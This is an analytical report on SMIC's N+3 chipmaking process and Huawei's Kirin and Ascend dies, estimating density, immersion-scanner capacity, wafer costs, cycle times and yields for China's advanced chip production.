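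The most detailed public measurements of N+3 come from Ahmad and Wagner, who examined Huawei's Kirin 9030 smartphone processor. They cut through the chip in two directions and imaged the slices with an electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same with the Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes for the Taiwanese designer MediaTek on N6, an improved 7nm-class process that uses some EUV.

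The table gives pitches in nanometres and numbers the wiring layers upwards from M0, the layer just above the transistors. The N+2 figures are calculated from reported percentage changes. "At least double" marks layers whose patterning method is not reported but whose pitch is too fine for a single exposure.

| Layer | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Patterning on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | – | 30–32 | 34 | quadruple |
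| Gates | 63 | 57 | 57 | at least double |
| M0 | 40 | 32.5 | 40 | quadruple |
| M1 | 42 | 38 | 57 | double |
| M2 | 42 | 40 | 40 | double |
| M3 | 44 | 44 | 40 | at least double |
| M4–M6 | – | 80–82 | – | single |

Fins are the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current. Two sets of mandrels could have produced the fin spacing in the processor cores. Ahmad and Wagner resolved the question by chance, when one of their cuts landed on a block of cache memory with a more complicated fin pattern. A single grid of mandrels 128nm apart, with that spacing divided by four, explains both patterns.

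M0 is the layer that distinguishes N+3 from its predecessor, N+2. Double patterning could still print N+2's tightest wires, which had a 40nm pitch. N+3's M0 pitch of 32.5nm is too tight for that, so SMIC had to add a second round of spacers. The M0 wires are 21.5 to 24nm wide, which leaves gaps of only about 10nm, so a cut has a margin of roughly 5nm on each side unless SMIC uses different materials for neighbouring lines. The older scanners' overlay error, up to 2.4nm even in the favourable case, could use up about half of that margin.

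N+3's M0 pitch is also smaller than the 36nm pitch in the first processors on Intel's 18A, a far more advanced process. Intel can space these wires farther apart because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front for signals. A chip's tightest pitch is therefore a poor measure of how advanced its process is.

### Matching density

Density depends on the size of the standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers assemble a processor. Two dimensions matter most: the gate pitch, which sets how closely transistors sit along a row, and the cell height, which sets how closely the rows sit. Ahmad and Wagner calculate density from the areas of two common cells, a simple logic gate (60 percent of the weight) and a flip-flop, which stores one bit (40 percent). All of their figures for SMIC and N6 fit a simple rule:

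$$\text{density} \approx \frac{1.47}{\text{gate pitch} \times \text{cell height}}$$

N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, 57nm, but N+3's cells are 228nm high and N6's are 240nm. N+3 is therefore slightly denser, with a calculated 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against N6's 107.7 million. The same calculation gives about 93 million for N+2, whose cells are 252nm high.

Part of the gain came from finer patterning and part from changes SMIC made to the cell layout. SMIC placed each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, rather than to one side as in N6, which makes each cell shorter. The densest cells in both N+3 and N6 use two fins per transistor, where early fin-based processes used three or four. Both processes also leave one gate pitch between neighbouring cells instead of two.

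### Why equal density does not give equal performance

The Kirin 9030 Pro, the faster version of the chip, performs about as well as leading Android phone processors from three years earlier, but its efficiency is further behind. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt.

Most of that gap comes from newer TSMC processes and core design, rather than from the difference between N+3 and N6. N6 is several generations old, and Apple and the American chip designer Qualcomm now use TSMC processes that are denser and reach a given speed at a lower voltage. Apple's M1, from 2020, is a fairer comparison because it draws about as much power per core and TSMC made it on a 5nm process. Its fast core is 57 percent faster than Huawei's overall and 35 percent faster per clock cycle, so its clock speed is only about 16 percent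 higher. Work per cycle depends mainly on design, which suggests that Huawei's core design accounts for more of this gap than SMIC's process does. The two are hard to separate completely, because a better process also lets designers fit larger cores into the same area and power budget.

N+3 has features that probably limit speed at any given density. A transistor with two fins carries less current than one with three. TSMC offers N6 customers larger three-fin cells for the circuits that limit a chip's speed, but Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the parts of the Kirin they examined. The narrow M0 wires probably also limit speed, because they taper towards the bottom and contain a large share of barrier material, which keeps copper from leaking into its surroundings but conducts less well than copper. In testing, the Kirin's medium and small cores also failed to hold their rated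 top speeds, possibly because of limits on heat, power or stability.

Nobody has published a test of the same core on N+3 and N6, so the difference in their efficiency remains unmeasured. There is stronger evidence that N+3 is harder to manufacture, because its wiring needs quadruple patterning and N6's does not. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that N+3 works for phone chips but predicts low yields on much larger AI dies.

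### Does SMIC already have a 5nm process?

Based on measured dimensions, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes the N+3 process used for the Kirin 9030 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Before the chip was examined, some observers had thought it might be 5nm. A week after that report, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described the performance of N+3 as approaching 5nm-class technology. This looser description is easy to mistake for a finding that SMIC had reached 5nm.

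N+3 is closer to TSMC's 5nm process in metal pitch but much closer to 7nm in density. Its tightest metal pitch is 32.5nm, compared with 40nm for TSMC's 7nm process and 28nm for its 5nm process. TSMC's N5 has about 138 million transistors per square millimetre on Ahmad and Wagner's measure, and N+3's density is only about a fifth of the way from N6's to N5's. Density is the better guide here because it determines how much circuitry fits on a wafer, and by that standard SMIC does not yet have a 5nm process in production. Estimates that count N+3 wafers as 5nm capacity overstate what those wafers can hold.

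Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* reports that SMIC developed its N+3 process with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. If so, SMIC raised its density by about 22 percent over N+2 without moving to a better generation of scanner.

### What N+4 and N+5 would require

SMIC has published no dimensions for its next processes. Ahmad and Wagner projected them from the room left in N+3's design, so the figures below describe what SMIC could plausibly do with DUV machines:

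| | N+3 (measured) | N+4 (projected) | N+5 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57nm | 54nm | 53nm |
| Cell height | 228nm | 198nm | 170nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
| Comparable process | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 | Intel 18A, high-performance cells |

Most of the gain at N+4 would come from shorter cells. SMIC could run four M0 wires through each cell instead of five and narrow the strip that separates the cell's two kinds of transistor. Intel and TSMC have both narrowed this strip. The 54nm gate pitch also has a precedent, because Intel reached about the same pitch without EUV on the process it now calls Intel 7.

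The wiring would be harder because shorter cells leave less room for M2, which carries signals between cells. To keep the same number of M2 wires per cell, SMIC would have to reduce the pitch from 40nm to about 35nm. Double patterning can't reach that even in theory, because half of 71.5nm, the smallest pitch a single exposure can print, is almost 36nm. M2 would therefore move to quadruple patterning.

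N+3 fits three M1 wires into the width of two gates. Keeping that ratio at N+4 would give M1 a pitch of 36nm, which is at the theoretical limit of double patterning and beyond the practical limit, so M1 would probably need quadruple patterning too. SMIC could instead use one M1 wire per gate, which would relax the pitch to 54nm but give designers fewer ways to connect the transistors. Depending on that choice, N+4 would use quadruple patterning for two or three wiring layers, compared with one on N+3.

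None of these changes is implausible alone, but together they make N+4 a harder step than N+3 was, with more masks and less tolerance for error. Ahmad and Wagner expect it to take longer and cost more. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 950 and 960 accelerators to use N+3, and thinks the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will probably move to N+4.

For N+5, SMIC would instead move the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, leaving more space for the signal wires on the front. M0 could widen slightly to about 34nm, which would still require quadruple patterning, and M2 could widen further. The wider spacing would be easier for the scanners to print, but SMIC would have to thin the wafer, expose contacts from behind and align the back with the front. The resulting chip would cost much more than one of similar density from a leading foundry. Epoch AI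 expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout this period. TSMC's N3P already has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term answer to the density limit is to stack chips. Its LogicFolding method splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, joining the copper pads on one die directly to those on the other. Signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the chip, which saves time and energy. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), a paper by the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, reports bonds 1.5 micrometres apart and wires about 30 percent shorter in a representative core.

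The first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, reached phones in autumn 2026. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes an N+3 die with most of the computing circuits, stacked above an N+2 die that holds cache and input/output circuits. Neither company has confirmed those processes. The chip therefore stacks fairly little logic on top of other logic. Bùi calls this first version deliberately conservative, with folding only along selected critical paths.

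Huawei puts the density of the new chip at 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro. Neither figure is comparable with a foundry's, because Huawei's formula, 2/(gate pitch × cell height), counts two working transistors at every position in a row. Real cells leave some positions empty. Ahmad and Wagner allow for this by using 1.47 instead of 2, and put the Kirin 9030 Pro, a flat chip made on N+3, at 113.4 million.

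The 238 million figure has a second problem, because it counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. Epoch AI notes that two full layers could reach at most about 310 million by this method. Huawei's published roadmap looks less dramatic after conversion to Ahmad and Wagner's measure, though the converted figures still count two or more layers over a single area:

| Year | Huawei's figure (million per mm²) | On Ahmad and Wagner's measure |
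|---|---|---|
| 2025, flat | 155 | about 114 |
| 2026, first stacked chip | 238 | about 175 |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| 2031 | 400 | 295 |

This way of counting would raise the figures for other companies' stacked chips just as much. Ahmad and Wagner apply it to AMD's MI450X accelerator and get about 460 million for 2026.

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding, which stacks one die on another, in its AI accelerators until the Ascend 990, around 2030. Even then, stacking will do little to increase the number of chips China can make with its scanners, because the fab still has to print every layer of both dies. According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), each of the Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies measures about 121 square millimetres. The pair uses about 241 square millimetres of wafer, compared with about 140 for the Kirin 9030. Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per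 square millimetre falls to 119 million when the area of both dies is counted, which is lower than its figure for the unstacked chip.

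## From scanner hours to wafers per month

Every exposure takes up scanner time, so a fleet of scanners can process far fewer 7nm-class wafers than 28nm ones. A simple equation converts scanners into wafer starts per month (wspm), the usual unit of fab capacity:

$$\text{wspm} = \frac{N \times T \times H \times U}{P}$$

N is the number of immersion scanners, T is the number of wafers each can expose per hour, H is the number of hours in a month, and U is the effective utilisation, which accounts for lost time. P is the number of immersion passes per wafer, where a pass is one exposure of one wafer. Passes through dry or EUV machines don't count because they use no immersion scanner time. The result is the number of wafers per month that could be made if only the scanners limited output.

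### Speed and utilisation

ASML (2015) rated the NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers per hour at launch, 10 percent faster than before. The company's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* gives 330 for that newer version. The more accurate NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i are slower than the NXT:1980Fi, at 275 and 295 wafers per hour according to Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*, a 2021 article in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips.

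Fabs rarely reach these speeds on difficult layers. Layers that need more light take longer to expose. Moving the wafer faster under the lens also disturbs alignment, because bubbles form in the water and small droplets stay behind on the silicon (Raaijmakers 2026, *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*). An average of 250 wafers per hour is reasonable for China's 7nm-capable machines, with a plausible range of 200 to 300.

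A month has 730 hours on average, but nobody has published how much of that time SMIC's scanners are in use. On its page for the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, ASML claims uptime above 97 percent, though a working scanner can still stand idle while it waits for wafers. SemiAnalysis puts the long-run utilisation of whole fabs at about 80 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives 78 percent. If test wafers, mask changes and repeats of failed exposures take up a sixth of that time, 65 percent is left.

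That could be too pessimistic, since the 80 percent figure includes periods of weak demand, while SMIC cannot meet the demand for its advanced chips. It could also be too optimistic for older scanners running on unofficial parts. A range of 50 to 85 percent covers both cases.

Fedasiuk and Torres give a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year for one scanner, based on running nonstop at 275 wafers per hour. At 250 wafers per hour and 65 percent utilisation, the same scanner makes about 1.4 million passes.

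### Where the figure of 34 passes comes from

The most widely quoted pass count for 7nm chips made without EUV is 34, a figure from Martin van den Brink, then ASML's president and chief technology officer. The earliest known record of it is a trade report on his September 2014 keynote, quoted in an AnandTech forum thread, *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. According to that report, immersion machines would need 34 steps to pattern a 7nm chip and EUV machines would need nine.

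Two months later, he gave investors the full comparison. The slides, van den Brink (2014), in *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond*, count both the lithography steps and the overlay measurements that check them:

| Process | Lithography steps | Overlay measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 6 | 7 |
| 20nm | 8 | 9–11 |
| 10nm | 23 | 36–40 |
| 7nm, all immersion | 34 | 59–65 |
| 7nm, all EUV | 9 | 12 |

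Some later accounts wrongly turned this into 34 passes per layer. The slide labels every mask separately and shows 34 masks across seven layers, with two to nine masks per layer. In an interview that year, Van den Brink said some 7nm layers would need as many as 13 immersion passes without EUV, according to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*.

The slide's figure of 34 also doesn't cover every exposure on the chip. The slide gives six steps for 28nm, far too few for a complete chip, so it must count only the critical layers, those with the finest patterns. Fedasiuk and Torres' figure of more than 80 lithography steps for a 7nm chip includes the coarser layers, many of which a fab can print on cheaper dry machines.

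The number was also a forecast, which ASML made four years before TSMC began 7nm production. ASML was selling EUV machines, and a high count for immersion helped its case for them. The number is still useful as a rough figure, but the real count depends on the process.

### Mask counts for SMIC's processes

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* documents every lithography mask in SMIC's newest process, but it is available only to paying customers, so public estimates rely on partial counts.

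One such count is about 19 masks without EUV and about 10 with it. Tom's Hardware attributes it to "one published comparison of SMIC's process" but doesn't name the publication. The comparison is with N7+, TSMC's first process to use EUV, and covers only masks for spacer-based patterning from the transistors up to the second metal layer. Because the count is partial, the figure of 19 doesn't contradict van den Brink's 34, and the near-halving doesn't apply to the whole wafer.

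A more detailed estimate comes from an analysis posted on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, whose author inferred the number of exposures from the shapes of the wires in chips that others had cut open:

| Wiring layer | N+2 exposures | N+3 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | 4 | 4–5 |
| M1 | 4 | 4 |
| M2 | 3 | 3 |
| M3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 14–15 |

Most of these exposures cut lines rather than form them. M0 on N+2, for example, takes one exposure to print the mandrels and three to cut the wires. N+3 can have a much finer M0 than N+2 with at most one more exposure, because its second round of spacers needs no scanner. Whether N+3 needs a fifth exposure depends on whether SMIC makes neighbouring lines from different materials, which would allow larger cuts on fewer masks.

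The post assigns quadruple patterning to M1, where Ahmad and Wagner found double patterning. This makes no difference to the pass count.

The total leaves out the vias between these layers, which according to the post can need almost as many masks as the wires. If they do, the lower wiring alone takes close to 30 passes. Fins, gates, transistor contacts and the higher wiring layers that need a single immersion exposure each add more. Van den Brink's figure of 34 may therefore be somewhat low for N+3, and 30 to 50 is a sensible range for 7nm-class chips made without EUV.

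Van den Brink's count of nine steps is too low for a 7nm process that uses EUV on only some layers, because it assumes EUV on every critical layer. Semiconductor Engineering reported before 7nm production began that Intel and Samsung hoped to use EUV only on select layers. If each EUV exposure replaces three immersion exposures, using EUV on five layers would cut the number of immersion passes from 34 to 19. Subtracting the nine masks saved in the N7+ comparison from 34 instead gives 25. A range of 19 to 25 immersion passes, plus a few on EUV machines, also fits Fedasiuk and Torres' estimate that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC.

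A 5nm-class process without EUV would need many more passes. *CSTIC 2023*, a SemiWiki post by Chen, describes a Shanghai group's proposal for such a process, with up to six masks on some layers. Chen estimates that the multipatterned layers alone would need about 80 masks. The proposed chip had a gate pitch of about 50nm and a minimum metal pitch of about 30nm. Both are tighter than Ahmad and Wagner project for SMIC's N+4, so N+4 could need fewer passes, perhaps 50 to 80.

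### A worked example

At 250 wafers per hour, 65 percent utilisation and 34 passes, one scanner supports about 3,500 wspm:

$$\frac{250 \times 730 \times 0.65}{34} \approx 3{,}490$$

For comparison, SemiAnalysis made what it called a conservative forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would have 45,000 wspm of capacity at 7nm and below by the end of that year. The table changes one input at a time, then several together:

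| Case | wspm per scanner | Scanners for 45,000 wspm |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3,500 | 13 |
| 200 wafers per hour | 2,800 | 17 |
| 300 wafers per hour | 4,200 | 11 |
| 50% utilisation | 2,700 | 17 |
| 85% utilisation | 4,600 | 10 |
| 30 passes | 4,000 | 12 |
| 50 passes | 2,400 | 19 |
| All three unfavourable | 1,500 | 31 |
| All three favourable | 6,200 | 8 |
| 5nm-class, 80 passes | 1,500 | 31 |

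On these figures, SMIC would need 8 to 31 of China's 250 to 350 immersion scanners for its 7nm-class production. Even under an extreme assumption about passes, it would need only 44. That assumes all 80 of Fedasiuk and Torres' lithography steps use immersion scanners and a dozen of them need four passes each, for a total of 116 passes per wafer.

Production targets also look modest by this measure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports a goal of 100,000 wafers per month at 7nm and 5nm within two years. At 34 passes per wafer, that would take 29 scanners, or 68 if every wafer were 5nm-class and needed 80 passes.

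Fedasiuk and Torres reach a similar conclusion. They estimate that the roughly 90 immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could support "several million" 7nm-class wafer starts. They give no period but probably mean a year, since 90 scanners in the worked example support 3.8 million wafers a year, or about 314,000 a month. That monthly figure is seven times SemiAnalysis' figure for SMIC, and it counts only the scanners bought in one year. The whole fleet could in theory support 870,000 to 1.2 million wspm.

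China makes far fewer advanced wafers than that. Errors in the inputs can't explain the gap, since the worst case in the table lowers the result by little more than half. Most of the scanners must be used for other work, or something other than scanners must limit the advanced lines.

### What else could limit output

Most of the fleet is already used for other chips, and moving a scanner to advanced chips greatly reduces the number of wafers it can process. At van den Brink's figure of six critical steps per wafer, a scanner making 28nm chips supports almost 20,000 wspm. Each 7nm-class wafer therefore displaces five or six 28nm wafers. Memory makers also compete for these scanners. CXMT has to use immersion multipatterning for its newest DRAM, and Tom's Hardware expects lithography, rather than cleanroom space, to limit the company's growth.

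Scanners also differ in accuracy, so a fab can't run every layer on every machine. ASML markets the NXT:1980Fi, which probably made up most of China's 2024 purchases, for "mid-critical" layers just above the most sensitive ones. The hardest layers may need an NXT:2000i or NXT:2050i. According to the SemiWiki analysis, SMIC has at least five NXT:2000i and four NXT:2050i scanners, which is more than enough for the N+3 layers that need them.

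The capacity equation supports that judgement. If half of the 34 passes needed those nine machines, they could handle about 63,000 wspm at the speed and utilisation of the worked example. But the author doesn't know how many of the nine are fully operational. With five in use, the limit would be about 35,000 wspm, below SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's capacity. A shortage of the best scanners could therefore limit output even while older ones are idle.

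Assigning layers to particular scanners reduces the usable time further. Two layers line up best when the same scanner prints both, because its small distortions largely cancel out. ASML gives a matched overlay of 2.5nm between NXT:1980Fi machines. It demonstrated 1.2nm on a single wafer holder with the NXT:1980Di, though American export rules class that model above 1.50nm.

A fab can get the smaller error by sending each wafer back to the same scanner for every critical exposure. The wafer then has to wait if that scanner is busy or under repair, even when another is free. Raaijmakers notes that matching the scanners in a mixed fleet takes years of calibration and software work. SMIC's fleet, bought over many years and partly upgraded with second-hand parts, is probably harder to match than one of identical new machines.

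The rest of the line needs enough capacity for the extra deposition, etching and measurement. The number of overlay checks grows even faster than the number of exposures, from seven at 28nm to about 60 at 7nm by van den Brink's count. Fabs usually check only a sample of wafers, but they have to sample more when the margin for error is smaller. If a check fails before etching, the fab can strip the resist and expose the wafer again, which takes another pass through the scanner.

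The SemiWiki analysis attributes N+3's reportedly poor yield more to spacer deposition and etching than to the scanners. It also notes that Intel reached a tighter gate pitch than SMIC with the same generation of scanner, so the scanner generation cannot explain the difference.

Cleanroom space and other equipment could limit output even where the process works. The industry body SEMI describes a fab with more than 5,000 tools and 400,000 wafers in process, which at its four-month cycle time means about 100,000 wspm. At 34 immersion passes per wafer, fewer than 30 of those tools would need to be immersion scanners. A chipmaker that wants to double its advanced output therefore has to find cleanroom space and thousands of other machines, some of which are also under export controls.

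No public data show which of these limits SMIC reaches first. But the scanner arithmetic makes it unlikely that a general shortage of immersion scanners is limiting its present output. A shortage of the most accurate models, or of etching, deposition and inspection equipment, is more plausible.

### Cost per wafer

Fedasiuk and Torres repeat the usual estimate that a 5nm wafer from SMIC would cost 40 to 50 percent more than one from TSMC. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) gives a premium of up to 50 percent and attributes it to industry sources cited by the technology site Wccftech. Both figures may well come from the same rumour.

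The figure is weak evidence about current costs. It describes a 5nm process that SMIC was expected to finish in 2025, but the process that reached the market that year, N+3, was 7nm-class. The premium is also per wafer, so it doesn't account for yield. TrendForce's report put SMIC's 5nm yield at a third of TSMC's, so each working chip would cost about four and a half times as much as TSMC's.

No comparable public estimate exists for 7nm. The lack of EUV alone need not add much, because TSMC and Intel also made 7nm-class chips without it, as TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* notes. Estimates of the cost per layer differ on whether EUV or multiple immersion exposures are cheaper. In 2014 van den Brink put the cost of one layer made with four immersion exposures at about 170 percent of the cost of a single EUV exposure. But SemiWiki's *Extension of DUV Multipatterning Toward 3nm*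 used cost estimates from 2021 and found two immersion exposures much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and four immersion exposures cheaper than two EUV exposures.

The later estimates are better evidence because they date from after EUV entered production and don't come from its only seller. But they cover only patterning and leave out the chips lost when an extra step goes wrong. TSMC says yield improves when customers move a design from N7 to N6, because N6 uses fewer masks and a simpler process.

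Scanners are a small part of the cost per wafer. Fedasiuk and Torres' valuation implies $55 million to $78 million per machine. Spread over five years at 3,500 wspm, that adds about $260 to $370 per wafer. Even at 80 passes, it would add $620 to $880. SMIC's higher costs must therefore come mainly from the other steps and from running the line less efficiently. These costs are unlikely to stop production, because the state can absorb them more easily than a commercial chipmaker could.

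### Cycle time

SMIC also takes much longer than TSMC to finish a wafer. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to get from starting a wafer to a packaged Ascend accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware, which gives about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the TSMC figure appears to leave out packaging. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, a copy of an earlier Tom's Hardware article, splits the estimate into two stages:

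| Stage | SMIC | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | about 6 months | 90–100 days |
| Packaging | about 2 months | 30–60 days |
| Total | about 8 months | 4–5 months |

SMIC therefore takes about twice as long as TSMC to process a wafer, but less than twice as long overall. Multipatterning can't be the whole reason, because the TSMC range includes N7, which also uses no EUV. The article suggests SMIC may have slower tools, less automation or too few of the better scanners.

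Queues are another likely cause. In the simplest queueing model, if a tool is busy for a fraction U of the time, a wafer waits U/(1 − U) times as long as the tool takes to process it. The wait is just under twice the processing time when the tool is busy 65 percent of the time, and nine times the processing time at 90 percent. A few overloaded tools can therefore add months to production while most of the fab has spare capacity, which would fit a shortage of particular scanners or inspection machines.

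A long cycle time doesn't by itself reduce monthly output. If a fab starts 45,000 wafers a month and each takes six months to process, it has 270,000 wafers in progress, twice as many as if each took three months. In both cases it finishes 45,000 a month before losses. The extra wafers tie up money and storage space.

The delay matters more when a fab is growing or trying to improve. Wafers started on a new line in January become accelerators in about September, so a capacity increase late in the year adds almost nothing to that year's chip output. Engineers also have to wait longer to learn whether a change to an early step has worked. At six months per wafer, they can see the results of two full production runs in a year, compared with nearly four at TSMC.

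## Defects, die size and usable chips per wafer

Yield, the share of dies on a finished wafer that work, depends on the size of the die as well as the quality of the fab. A process that makes small phone chips profitably can still produce large AI dies that are mostly defective. Reports of SMIC's yield range from "good" to 20 percent, partly because they refer to chips of different sizes and count different kinds of failure.

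### What a quoted yield covers

Random defects are stray particles, scratches and holes that can occur anywhere on the wafer. A larger die is more likely to contain one, so the share of dies lost to these defects grows with die area.

Systematic faults come from the patterning itself. If a cut mask is misaligned or a spacer comes out too thick, the same wires can fail on die after die. These losses depend less on die size, because a badly aligned exposure ruins small dies as easily as large ones. Multipatterning makes such faults more likely. Tom's Hardware reported that Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its tight metal pitch.

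Other dies work but run too slowly or use too much power. Chipmakers test the dies and sort them by performance, which they call binning. A company with too few good dies can relax its standards, but its products will then vary more. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) reports that when Samsung made a Qualcomm phone processor with poor yields, performance differed by more than 10 percent between devices with the same chip. AI chips also contain many copies of the same core, so a company can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip.

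The last losses come in packaging. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM, and one bad connection can waste all ten parts. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that roughly 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. If every part carries the same risk, each has about a 97 percent chance of success. At that rate, only 56 percent of packages with twenty parts would survive.

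A quoted yield usually means the share of dies on a wafer that pass their tests. It reflects losses from random defects, systematic faults and most performance failures, but not from packaging. Press reports are often less clear. The Financial Times described its figure for Huawei as "the percentage of functional chips made on its production line", in a passage quoted by Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*. That could refer to dies or finished packages, and may or may not include chips with a few disabled cores.

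### Two yield models

The simplest model covers random defects only. It assumes that they land independently of each other and that any defect kills the die. If D is the defect density and A the area of the die, the average die has DA defects. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability that a die has none:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Defect density is normally measured in defects per square centimetre, and anything below 0.5 is usually good (Cutress 2020, *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*). But a density that is good for a phone chip can be poor for a large AI chip. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, half of 140-square-millimetre dies would work, but fewer than 4 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies would.

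Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch may put five defects on one die and none on its neighbours, which wastes one die instead of five. The negative binomial model allows for this by letting the defect density vary across the wafer and between wafers:

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{DA}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

The parameter α describes how strongly defects cluster. Low values mean strong clustering, and as α rises the formula approaches the Poisson result. A value of 2 represents fairly strong clustering.

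The Poisson and clustered models give nearly the same yield for small dies. For a 140-square-millimetre die at 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson model gives 82 percent and the clustered model 83 percent. The gap widens as dies get larger, so a defect density estimated from phone chips gives a less certain yield for AI chips, which are larger.

### Where the 0.14 figure comes from

The usual estimate of defect density for SMIC's 7nm-class production, about 0.14 per square centimetre, comes from a September 2023 SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues. They wrote it soon after Huawei released a phone with an N+2 processor. They had heard "a few soft remarks" from sources in China that the yield was good and that the defect density was "allegedly" around that figure. They put the density of TSMC's N5 and N6 processes at about half as much.

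They called this hearsay and looked for other evidence. Microscope images showed clean, uniform transistors and wires, which would be unusual for a process with very low yield. Posts on Chinese forums also suggested that performance varied little between phones, so Huawei had probably not relaxed its standards to use more of the dies. They therefore rejected claims that the yield was only 10 percent, but said the share of dies that met speed and power targets was unknown.

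In 2026, Tom's Hardware repeated the figure as SemiAnalysis' estimate for SMIC's 7nm process, without giving its date or origin. The figure is now three years old and applies to N+2, while Huawei's newest AI chips use N+3. SMIC has probably improved N+2 since then, but N+3 is newer and harder to make. The figure is therefore best treated as a central estimate, with half and double that defect density as plausible alternatives.

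### Two Ascend dies

Epoch AI gives the area of each logic die as about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C and about 400 in the Ascend 950. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer of diameter d:

$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300mm wafer, the formula gives 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. Real counts are slightly lower because the saw needs gaps between dies and the wafer's outer rim is unusable.

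At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson yield of the larger die is:

$$Y = e^{-0.14 \times 6.65} \approx 0.39$$

About 32 of the 80 dies therefore work. For the smaller die, the yield is 57 percent, or 82 of 143. The table repeats the calculation at half and double the defect density and adds the clustered model with α set to 2:

| Die and defects per cm² | Poisson yield | Good dies per wafer | Clustered yield | Good dies per wafer |
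|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm², 0.07 | 63% | 50 | 66% | 53 |
| 665 mm², 0.14 | 39% | 32 | 47% | 37 |
| 665 mm², 0.28 | 16% | 12 | 27% | 21 |
| 400 mm², 0.07 | 76% | 108 | 77% | 110 |
| 400 mm², 0.14 | 57% | 82 | 61% | 87 |
| 400 mm², 0.28 | 33% | 47 | 41% | 59 |

Doubling the defect density cuts output of the larger die by more than 60 percent, but output of the smaller die by only 43 percent. The choice of model matters most in the worst case for the larger die, where assuming that defects cluster raises the number of good dies from 12 to 21.

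For comparison, a wafer of phone processors the size of the Kirin 9030 (140 square millimetres) would provide about 370 good dies at 0.14 defects per square centimetre. This helps to explain SemiAnalysis's remark in September 2025 that SMIC gave relatively little capacity to Ascend dies because phone chips made better business sense. SemiAnalysis also called SMIC's 7nm-class yields poor at that time, while Patel and colleagues had called them good two years earlier. The two descriptions are compatible because the earlier one was about a phone chip and the later one was mainly about large dies.

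### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

The main compute die of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, measured 456 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*. Huawei used a much larger die for the 910B and put two of those dies in the 910C. For the 950 it went back to smaller dies, pairing two of about 400 square millimetres each.

Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950. A die that TSMC can make with acceptable losses may be too large for SMIC.

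In the model, a wafer with 0.14 defects per square centimetre provides Huawei with enough usable logic dies for 16 of the 910C or 41 of the 950, each of which needs two. The 950 is less powerful, however. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) puts the 910C at up to 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, equivalent to 1,600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 63 percent of the 910C's computing power, with 60 percent of the silicon.

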